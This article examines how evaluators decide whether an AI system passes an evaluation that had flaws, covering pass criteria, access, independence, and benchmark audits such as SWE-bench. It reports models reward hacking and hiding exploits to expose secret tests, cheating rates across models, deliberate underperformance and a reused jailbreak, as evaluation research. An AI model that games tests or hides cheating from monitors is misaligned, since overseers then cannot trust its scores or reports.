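# Deciding whether an AI system passes an evaluation that had documented flaws

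## What it means for an AI system to pass, and what counts as an irregularity

An AI evaluation is one or more tests run on an AI system to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave, usually because someone has to decide whether to release, buy or restrict it. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on the same set-up. The score was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating runs. METR had to report even though it considered none of these figures robust.

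The hours measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave the lowest figure. Counting those runs as successes gave the highest. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours and no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR published all three figures. Even without a reliable measurement of the time horizon, it judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Whether METR should have reached a conclusion is hard to discuss without first defining some terms that people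 in the field use loosely.

### Claims and pass criteria

A system passes or fails with respect to a claim, which is the statement about the system that the evaluation has to support. The claim might be "this model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help" or "this model answers billing questions correctly". Public claims are often much broader than the results behind them. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that when a company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers actually measured and which claims that measurement supports.

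Evaluators can decide what counts as a pass and what counts as an irregularity before they start. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, because that definition limits what anyone can claim from the results. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

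The pass criterion is the result, fixed before testing, at which the claim counts as supported. A threshold in a company's safety framework usually has to be made more specific before it can serve as one. For example, OpenAI treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A model also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. A test score doesn't directly show whether a model meets either condition, so someone still has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts and the success rate that separates a pass from a fail. The criterion might be no success in 20 attempts at each of 50 exploitation tasks.

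Fixing the criterion early prevents evaluators from seeing the results first and then choosing whichever criterion gives a convenient verdict. Suppose an employer wants a system to screen 1,000 job applicants, 100 of them strong. The system picks 300 people, including 96 of the strong applicants. Its recall (the share of strong applicants it found) is 96%, and its precision (the share of its picks who were strong) is 32%. It passes if the criterion is recall of at least 95% and fails if the criterion is precision of at least 50%. The Network notes that an employer might reasonably want either.

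The screening example is an attainment claim: the system reaches a required level of performance, so a high score passes. Much safety testing instead concerns rule-out claims, which state that a dangerous capability or tendency is absent or below a threshold, such as "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot fully automate AI research." For these, a low score passes. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR explained in January 2025 that AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify their releases, on the reasoning that a model that did badly on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. That argument stops working once the model can do the dangerous thing. The developer then needs to show that its safeguards work, and "the safeguards block these attacks" is an attainment claim, so a high score passes again.

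The direction of a fault matters because it determines which kind of claim the fault favors. A broken task that nobody could solve lowers the score, which makes a rule-out claim look better supported than it is and an attainment claim look worse. Leaked answers do the reverse. METR's practice of marking cheating runs as failures is strict if the question is whether a model is good enough, but generous if the question is whether it is too capable. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the generous and alarming readings differed by a factor of about 24.

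### Who gives the verdict

The developer builds the system and usually runs the first evaluations on it. The evaluator, which may be a team inside the developer or an outside organisation, runs tests and analyses the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation operating it. It reserves "audit" for a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. For example, an auditor might check that the developer shipped the same model it tested and left no bad runs out of the report.

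A certifying body certifies that a product meets a published standard, as Underwriters Laboratories does for consumer goods whose makers opt in and pay. The relying party is anyone who acts on the verdict. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, lists policymakers, regulators, companies in the industry and individual consumers among those who use evaluation reports to compare systems and make decisions about them.

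The verdict comes from whoever signs the conclusion about the claim, such as the certifying body in a certification scheme or the auditor in an audit. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) usually has neither, and the developer judges its own model against its own framework. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes risk assessment as work done by developers' internal teams, with outsiders confirming or supplementing it where appropriate. An outside evaluator can also reach a verdict, as METR did when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell below the Critical level, but that verdict did not bind OpenAI.

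The developer decides separately whether to release a model. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, meets the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and launched it with stronger protections. In the terms above, Astra failed a rule-out claim, and OpenAI released it based on a different claim, about safeguards.

### Irregularities, bad results and known limitations

An irregularity is a departure from the planned or required procedure, or a defect in the test itself, that could affect what the result shows. The Network calls the planned procedure the evaluation protocol, which covers all operating procedures, including which items to use, how to format prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. *PREP-Eval*, a scheme for registering AI evaluations in advance, has evaluators document and justify each deviation from the original plan, which makes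 selective reporting easier to spot. Changing the procedure can be legitimate. An evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may have to rewrite prompts between runs, and the Network accepts this as long as the evaluator records what changed, why, and how it affected the results.

Astra scored badly, but a bad result is not an irregularity, and nothing in the score suggests that the test went wrong. An evaluator who classifies bad results as irregularities gives the developer a reason to rerun the test until the score improves.

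Limitations known beforehand differ from irregularities. METR's tasks cannot measure reliably at 270 hours, whatever the model does, which limits the claims METR can make from the suite. The cheating was an irregularity because METR found it in the data and had to decide how to handle it.

The distinction between a limitation and an irregularity is not always clear. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it cut the scope of its work and then received four days, one fewer than agreed. SecureBio has also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluators, under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, 16 more than SecureBio received. Both sides accepted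 the five-day limit in advance, but that did not improve the evidence, so the sensible response was to make a narrower claim.

Whether something counts as an irregularity can also depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is about how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, a run in which the model extracts the hidden answer is invalid, because its score can't be taken at face value. The same run is a valid test of the claim that the model respects the limits of its task, and the model has failed it.

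### Five kinds of irregularity

It helps to sort irregularities by where they come from, since that largely determines who can repair them.

- Defects in the test: the developer trained the model on the benchmark's questions, so it scores higher than it would on unseen ones.
- Defects in running it: the evaluator uses a prompt format that the model handles badly, and the low score reflects the prompt.
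- Conduct of the model under test: GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret test suite, as METR found.
- Missing access: SecureBio receives four days with Astra where it had agreed on five.
- Conflicts of interest or interference: Accenture, a consulting firm, evaluates Anthropic while working with another part of the company to promote its AI tools to businesses.

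One event can belong to two of these. METR believes that the prompts in its testing software and the exact wording of task instructions also influence how often a model cheats, so part of what looks like the model's conduct may be a fault in how the evaluator ran the test. The evaluator can fix the wording and rerun the task, but the rerun may hide the model's disposition to cheat, which is itself a finding.

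Unlike the others, the last kind may leave no trace in the data. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post that reported the results. METR says that the review covered confidentiality and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Readers have only METR's word that nobody interfered, and METR was right to disclose what the contract allowed.

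### Third-party evaluation in late 2026

Most evaluations of frontier AI end in a published report, not a certificate. The report is often the developer's own "system card", which accompanies a new model, and NPR found that these cards can give little detail about how the results were reached. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing, in their full sense of the term, "does not yet exist". They do count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. At that time, most outside evaluators could query a model only as an ordinary customer could. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies.

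Pressure for more formal arrangements grew quickly in the autumn. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and at the end of the month six companies signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk staff, on terms described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, need the company's approval before they publish. SecureBio's own principles do not let developers redact a result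 because it is unfavourable, so the two rules are compatible only as long as Anthropic does not withhold approval for that reason.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four may see model checkpoints, source code and training data, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the deal falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

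Access does not guarantee that the tests are good. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a September article in Scientific American, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to conclude much from results outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford told NPR that each step from a single model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance ("It's a mess"). NPR and its interviewees still treated evaluations as having some value. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce still ranks evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has.

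The complaints about independence are more concrete. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, said the companies hold all the bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations. The EU's AI Act only recommends them, according to NPR. METR has disclosed that free use of the companies' products gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there. Most of this is testimony from people in a small field, some of whom campaign for mandatory evaluation, which is a reason to trust it somewhat less. There is less reason to doubt SecureBio's four days and METR's conflicts of interest, because each organisation disclosed them about its own work.

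Having evaluators work in a company's offices may make the problem worse. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents, but that auditors who share desks and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. Auditors may not be able to get that access without becoming close to the staff. Experts with no ties to the people they assess are also scarce. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with those they assess. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what independence and qualifications it should expect of outside evaluators.

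## Minimum conditions for giving any verdict

Sometimes an evaluator should give no verdict, not even a conditional one. If nobody can tell which version of a model was tested, adding "subject to a retest in six months" doesn't help, because there is no usable result to attach the condition to. No standard yet sets out the minimum conditions for a verdict on an AI system, but several documents on running evaluations cover most of what such a standard would contain.

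AEF-1, *Minimum operating conditions for independent third party AI evaluations*, comes closest to setting minimum conditions for giving a verdict. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

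Governments have produced three more. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, scores the answers. It draws on the second document, NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests by CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards agency NIST. CAISI had opened the draft for public comment by February (NIST, 2026). The third, Appendix 3 of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, requires model evaluations to show internal validity (the result is true of the test itself), external validity (it carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain it again).

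Developers have published their own advice in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) and the Frontier Model Forum's August 2025 report. Brundage and colleagues set out what a full audit would need. Each group's recommendations reflect its position. Evaluators want independence and openness about limits on publication. OpenAI lists six things a report should contain, from the claim to the validity checks, but not who paid the evaluator or who could block the report. Brundage's institute is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, so agreement between his paper and AEF-1 is weaker confirmation than it looks.

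These documents yield eight candidate conditions. If one is missing, the gap is repairable if the evaluator can fill it after the test, for instance by rerunning some tasks. It is disclosable if the evaluator can't fill it but readers who know about it can still judge how much to trust the result. Otherwise it is fatal, and the evaluator can publish the data but should withhold the verdict.

| Condition | Who asks for it | If it is missing |
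|---|---|---|
| Claim and criterion fixed in advance | The Network; Brundage and colleagues | Fatal, unless every plausible criterion gives the same answer |
| Tested system matches the deployed one | Brundage and colleagues; OpenAI wants the tested system described | Repairable by retesting; fatal if nobody knows what ran |
| Adequate elicitation | The Network; NIST AI 800-2; OpenAI; Brundage and colleagues | Repairable while access lasts; afterwards fatal to a pass on a rule-out claim |
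| Validated grader | The Network | Repairable if the model's answers survive |
| Complete run logs | The Network; the Code, through reproducibility | Often repairable; fatal to most agent tests if no transcripts survive |
| Sufficient access | Brundage and colleagues; Frontier Model Forum; the Code | Disclosable with a narrower claim |
| Independence | AEF-1; Brundage and colleagues; Frontier Model Forum | Usually disclosable; fatal if pay depends on the result |
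| Freedom to publish | ISED; AEF-1 wants limits stated | Disclosable if the limits are narrow; fatal to a public verdict if the developer can block bad news |

For a rule-out claim, the conditions for a fail are much weaker than those for a pass. One genuine, documented success at building an exploit refutes the claim "this model cannot build exploits", even if the evaluator preregistered nothing, prompted the model badly and had only a customer's access. An evaluator working under those conditions could not have justified a pass.

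### Fixing the claim and the criterion first

Evaluators usually prove that the claim and the criterion came first through pre-registration. Brundage and colleagues define this as specifying the questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone knows the results. The Network's stricter definition requires evaluators to document, review and approve the experiments, along with draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a working example in which the school's assessors lock the clinical scenarios, the guides to expected responses and the scoring criteria before they review a system's outputs.

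Choosing the pass criterion after seeing the results makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a system with no real merit has a 10% chance of passing each of five reasonable-looking criteria by luck. If the evaluator picks one criterion beforehand, the chance of a false pass is 10%. If the evaluator looks at all five results and then adopts a criterion the system passed, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, assuming the five are independent. Real criteria overlap, so the increase would usually be smaller.

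Admitting that the criterion was chosen late doesn't fix the problem, because a reader can't correct for it without knowing how many other criteria might have been chosen, and the evaluator probably doesn't know either. The results can still suggest a criterion, but the evaluator has to apply it to new tasks to reach a verdict. The exception is a system that passes, or fails, every criterion anyone would plausibly have proposed, since the late choice then made no difference. The evaluator should list those criteria and show the result under each.

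A criterion can also be incomplete, for example if it doesn't specify how to count runs in which the model cheated. This is less serious than having no criterion, because the evaluator can report the result under each interpretation, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, and give a verdict if it is the same under all of them.

### Testing the right system, and testing it hard enough

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify that the system they evaluated matches the one the developer deployed, including its configuration and context of use. The model's name isn't enough to confirm this. OpenAI also wants reports to give the reasoning setting, the tools, the safeguards and the "harness", which is the software around the model that supplies prompts, memory and control logic. The same model can perform differently across providers, because a provider may compress it or configure it wrongly. The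 Network suggests running a small set of questions first and investigating any large difference from published scores.

When the tested version differs from the released one, the evaluator can rerun the tests on the released version. If the developer refuses, the evaluator can still give a verdict on the tested version, as long as they identify that version in the report. Some mismatches are deliberate. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing versions without safety guardrails to find out what could happen if the guardrails fail. If the unguarded version can't do something dangerous, the guarded one probably can't either. But tests of the unguarded version provide no evidence that the guardrails work.

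Elicitation is harder to settle, because evaluators cannot prove they have brought out everything a model can do. OpenAI reports that in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A pass on a rule-out claim at 10 million tokens would have been premature. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure". It says the report should present the result as a lower bound if scores are still rising when evaluators have gone as far as is feasible.

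Read strictly, that would prevent anyone from ever ruling out a capability. An evaluator can, however, support a claim that states the budget, such as "this model cannot do X with 100 million tokens and the tools a capable user would have". Whether real attackers have more resources is a separate question, which the relying party can then examine.

When the claim is about safeguards, evaluators also have to use a strong attack. The Institute's experts found a single jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that reused the jailbreak across turns. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about how the safeguards handle such prompts.

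Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they tune their prompts on the questions used for the final score, that score comes out too high, and the Network ranks this among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a rule of thumb, it recommends 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It notes that the absolute size of each set matters more than the percentages. With 100 questions, the split might be 3, 75 and 22, but a model that fails all 22 could still have a true success rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence, which may be too high for a dangerous capability.

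Evaluators can fix either fault while they still have access to the model, by improving the setup or writing new questions. Once access ends, they cannot justify a pass on a rule-out claim if elicitation was weak. Weak elicitation matters much less for an attainment claim, because a system that reached the required score with a poor prompt would probably reach it with a good one.

### Graders and logs

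When a language model does the grading, the Network wants evaluators to compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample. An evaluator who skipped this step can usually do it later, because grading errors don't change the tested model's answers. People can regrade a sample, estimate how often the grader was wrong and correct the scores. The main exception is a test in which the tested model sees its grades as it works. Grading errors then affect what it does next, so the evaluator has to run the test again.

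Evaluators can regrade a system's answers only if someone kept them. The Network asks for full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and actions in its environment, as well as the grader's logs. Evaluators should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, and label each run as debugging, development or final so that no one mistakes a lucky debugging run for a final one.

An evaluator may be able to rebuild a missing log from the provider's records, or replace it by running the task again. The rerun won't be an exact copy, since outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness. This is partly due to how providers batch requests. The evaluator should therefore treat the rerun as a new attempt and keep the result, whether it is a pass or a fail. The evaluator should also check which logs are missing, because losing logs mainly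 from runs that went badly could reverse the verdict, while losing the same number at random is a smaller problem.

Evaluators who have lost every transcript usually cannot give a verdict on a model that works through long tasks with tools. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. OpenAI recounts that human reviewers then found reward hacking among the successes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. With only the scores, METR could not have reviewed what the model did and might have kept the first estimate. Losing the transcripts matters less for a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, although evaluators could no longer check whether refusals or formatting errors caused wrong answers.

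### Access, independence and publication

The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues start with query access to the model under generous rate limits. As the audit has to provide more assurance, they add access to the model's weights and internal activations, permission to fine-tune it, and the company's records. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that finds query access insufficient for many rigorous audits. The Code asks for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

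Both sides could agree that the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being tested. Queries are enough to check whether a model answers billing questions correctly. They are a poor way to find out whether it underperforms on purpose, so OpenAI shares records of a model's intermediate reasoning with some evaluators. The two sides disagree mainly about who should decide what access is necessary, which at present is the developer. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, following established practice in financial auditing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that it may be hard to anticipate every form of access an evaluator will need, so a refusal may come only after the work has begun.

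An evaluator who lacked some access can usually still give a verdict by disclosing the gap and narrowing the claim to match. The evaluator cannot give a verdict if the narrower claim no longer answers the relying party's question.

AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues cite it for the rule that payment must not depend on the findings, but they consider that rule insufficient because an auditor may still hope for more work or continued access. They would also bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit and have audit firms avoid material dependence on one client. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few developers.

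In a small field, most ties of this kind have to be acceptable if disclosed, or nobody would be left to do the work. Disclosure isn't enough when the evaluator's fee depends on a pass, because an evaluation involves many small decisions, such as which runs to exclude or how to mark an ambiguous answer, and readers can't tell how the fee influenced each one. The remedy is for a second evaluator with no stake in the result to redo the analysis from the logs. This works only if the developer didn't control the logs. *Embedded Assessments* warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records can undermine independence.

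Developers usually judge their own frontier models, so requiring an outsider for every verdict would rule out most verdicts on those models. A developer can still give a verdict as long as it calls the result a self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues don't accept a company's internal audit team as independent, even when it operates separately from the product teams.

Limits on publication matter most when they let the developer choose which conclusions appear. For example, if ten evaluators test a dangerous model and each has a 20% chance of missing the danger, on average eight will fail the model and two will pass it. If the developer blocks the eight failing reports, the public sees only two passes. Even if those two reports mention the veto, readers won't know that eight others exist. Withholding dangerous details, by contrast, rarely affects a verdict. ISED makes maximum transparency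 the default, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that the Canadian approach still allows evaluators to hold back hazardous biology datasets or working jailbreaks.

A private verdict may still be useful to a developer that holds a veto. For a verdict to be useful to the public, the developer has to give up the veto before the results arrive. METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol is a borderline case because OpenAI held a partial veto and METR disclosed it.

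### Fixed checklists or the evaluator's judgment

Using the eight conditions as a checklist, and refusing a verdict whenever a box is empty, would run into two problems that Brundage and colleagues describe. The first is that when a measure becomes a target, companies optimise for the measure and not for safety. A developer could pre-register a trivially easy criterion, log everything and fill every box. The second is that standards take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months. NIST avoided detailed requirements in its outline for a general standard on AI testing because methods are changing so quickly.

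One objection to evaluator discretion is that it invites opinion shopping, in which a company looks for the evaluator most likely to pass it. If each evaluator decides how much elicitation is enough, the one that requires the least has a commercial advantage. Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. They propose fixing the goals, leaving the methods flexible and having an oversight body inspect the auditors. The body could give a second auditor the same access and check whether it reaches the same conclusion. No such body exists for frontier AI, so for now preventing opinion shopping depends largely on fixed rules.

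Some of the eight conditions are matters of fact and suit a checklist: whether the criterion came before the results, which model ran, whether the logs exist, who paid, and who could block publication. They won't go out of date when models improve. Whether elicitation, grading and access were adequate depends on the claim and on current techniques, so the evaluator has to use judgment and give reasons that another evaluator could challenge.

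It is hard to set a minimum time for an evaluation. If AEF-1's 20 business days were a strict rule, SecureBio could not have drawn any conclusion about GPT-6 Astra, including that the model was dangerous. Treating the figure as a guideline allows a narrow claim, but it also lets the next developer offer four days, as OpenAI did. A sensible compromise would be to apply the minimum strictly to passes on rule-out claims and leave other findings to the evaluator.

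Another objection to a long checklist is that small evaluators may not be able to afford it. Participants in discussions reported by the UK AI Security Institute did not settle which measures evaluators should put first when money, people and time are short. France's institute recommends starting with what matters to the decision, which favours the conditions whose absence would rule out a verdict.

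### What the standards leave out

The Network's guidance excludes the interpretation of results from its scope, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still not know whether the system passed. It tells evaluators who find a problem to document it, consider rerunning the affected parts and record what they did, but it doesn't specify how large a problem has to be before they should change or withhold the verdict.

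The guidance also excludes tests of attacks on safeguards, agents that carry out long tasks, how much a model helps people do harm, and how a model tends to behave, all of which matter for safety. The Network says that many of its practices apply to agents too, and refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR for the rest. OpenAI likewise leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment.

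Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for stating how much confidence an audit provides, but these levels don't define what counts as a pass.

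## Finding and recording what went wrong

Evaluators have to find a flaw before they can judge how much it matters, and even a carefully built test can have many. For example, OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in 2024 to fix an older benchmark. Three software experts independently reviewed each of the 1,699 candidate problems. After AI companies had reported scores on SWE-bench Verified for about 18 months, OpenAI re-examined 138 of its problems and found serious faults in most of them.

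Evaluators can look for flaws by reading transcripts, re-solving tasks that models fail, comparing the grader's judgments with people's, testing for contamination, and confirming which model ran and with what settings. Each check misses some flaws, and an evaluator who relies on one check may find only errors that push the score in one direction.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a run. The simplest check is to have a person read a random sample of transcripts. This usually finds common problems but often misses rare ones. If a model cheats in 0.8% of its runs, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no cheating is 0.992⁵⁰, or 67%. The evaluator would have to read about 370 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

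Starting with suspiciously good results is faster. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes doing this with OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR inspected the runs with unusually high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. It then read every run in those families and found far more cases, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced a high score. Failed attempts don't inflate the result, but they are still evidence of how the model behaves.

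This shortcut doesn't work when tasks are scored pass or fail, because a pass gained by cheating gets the same score as a legitimate one. Many tasks in HCAST, another suite METR used, are scored this way, so METR had a second model read o3's outputs and report suspected cheating. Both methods produced many false alarms.

The UK AI Security Institute also uses a language model as a monitor. The monitor reads all the reasoning and actions in a run, then labels both the run and each action. The Institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. It also tested the monitor on cases of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many it missed. The Institute treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. The estimate of missed cases may also be too low, because the test included only cheating that people had found.

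Because most runs are honest, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 1,000 runs. The monitor catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the 980 honest runs, which is 49. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are correct. People therefore need to read the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. They should also read some unflagged runs, since the monitor missed two in which the model cheated.

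Transcripts also leave out anything the model didn't write down, which may include having recognised the test. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety warns that developers may inadvertently train models to hide their tracks from monitors. Evaluators can partly get around this by planting tasks that have no honest solution, such as a coding task whose tests contradict its instructions. A pass on one of these tasks shows that something is wrong even if the transcript looks innocent.

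### How often models cheat

How much an evaluator has to read depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives reward-hacking rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. It is 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rates are 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

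At those rates, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have 8 invalid runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the rates may not carry over to other evaluations. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test, but IT Brew gives its cheating rate as 11% on CheatBench, the Center for AI Safety's benchmark. That was still the lowest rate on CheatBench, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%.

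An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A rate of about 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the evaluator might repair that scenario and keep the rest of the results. The published rates are useful for planning how many transcripts to read, but they can't replace reading them.

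Gray Swan also evaluates models privately for AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the field. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

### Re-solving the tasks that models fail

When a model fails a task, the task itself may be at fault. To find out, someone competent can attempt it using only the information the model had, then see whether the grader accepts a correct solution. An easier first step is to run the reference solution through the grader. The task is broken if the grader rejects that solution, but it may be unfair even if the solution passes, because the tests might accept only that solution.

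OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of those problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one problem asked for a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, while the tests covered three. The other 7 had miscellaneous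 faults.

The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are faulty. The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited problems, which aren't a random sample. OpenAI selected problems that its model failed, and tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so faulty problems were much more likely to be audited than sound ones. Applying 59.4% to all 500 problems would give 297 faulty ones, which is probably far too many, since o3 reliably solved the other 362.

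The same selection also misses tests that are so lax they accept wrong solutions. A model will pass such a test consistently, so the problem would never have entered the audit. An evaluator who re-examines only failures will mostly find errors that made the score too low, and each repair will raise it. This favors a developer who wants to support an attainment claim. The remedy is to examine a random sample of the passes just as closely. For a rule-out claim, the evaluator should check the failures first, since one of them may be a correct solution that the test wrongly rejected.

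### The audits of SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

After the first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after auditing the benchmark and estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In the first review, AI agents inspected each task's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers examined each task and together identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

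The 30% estimate lies between the two results. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not select, so the true share could be higher. The filter checked for tests that were too lax as well as too strict, which makes this audit more balanced than the first.

Some of the broken tasks could still be passed. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. On the engineers' count, it passed at least 105.

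Some of those tasks may have had lax tests, and on others the model may have guessed the hidden requirement or already known it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that models increasingly cheat on tests. Broken tasks may therefore raise a score as well as lower it.

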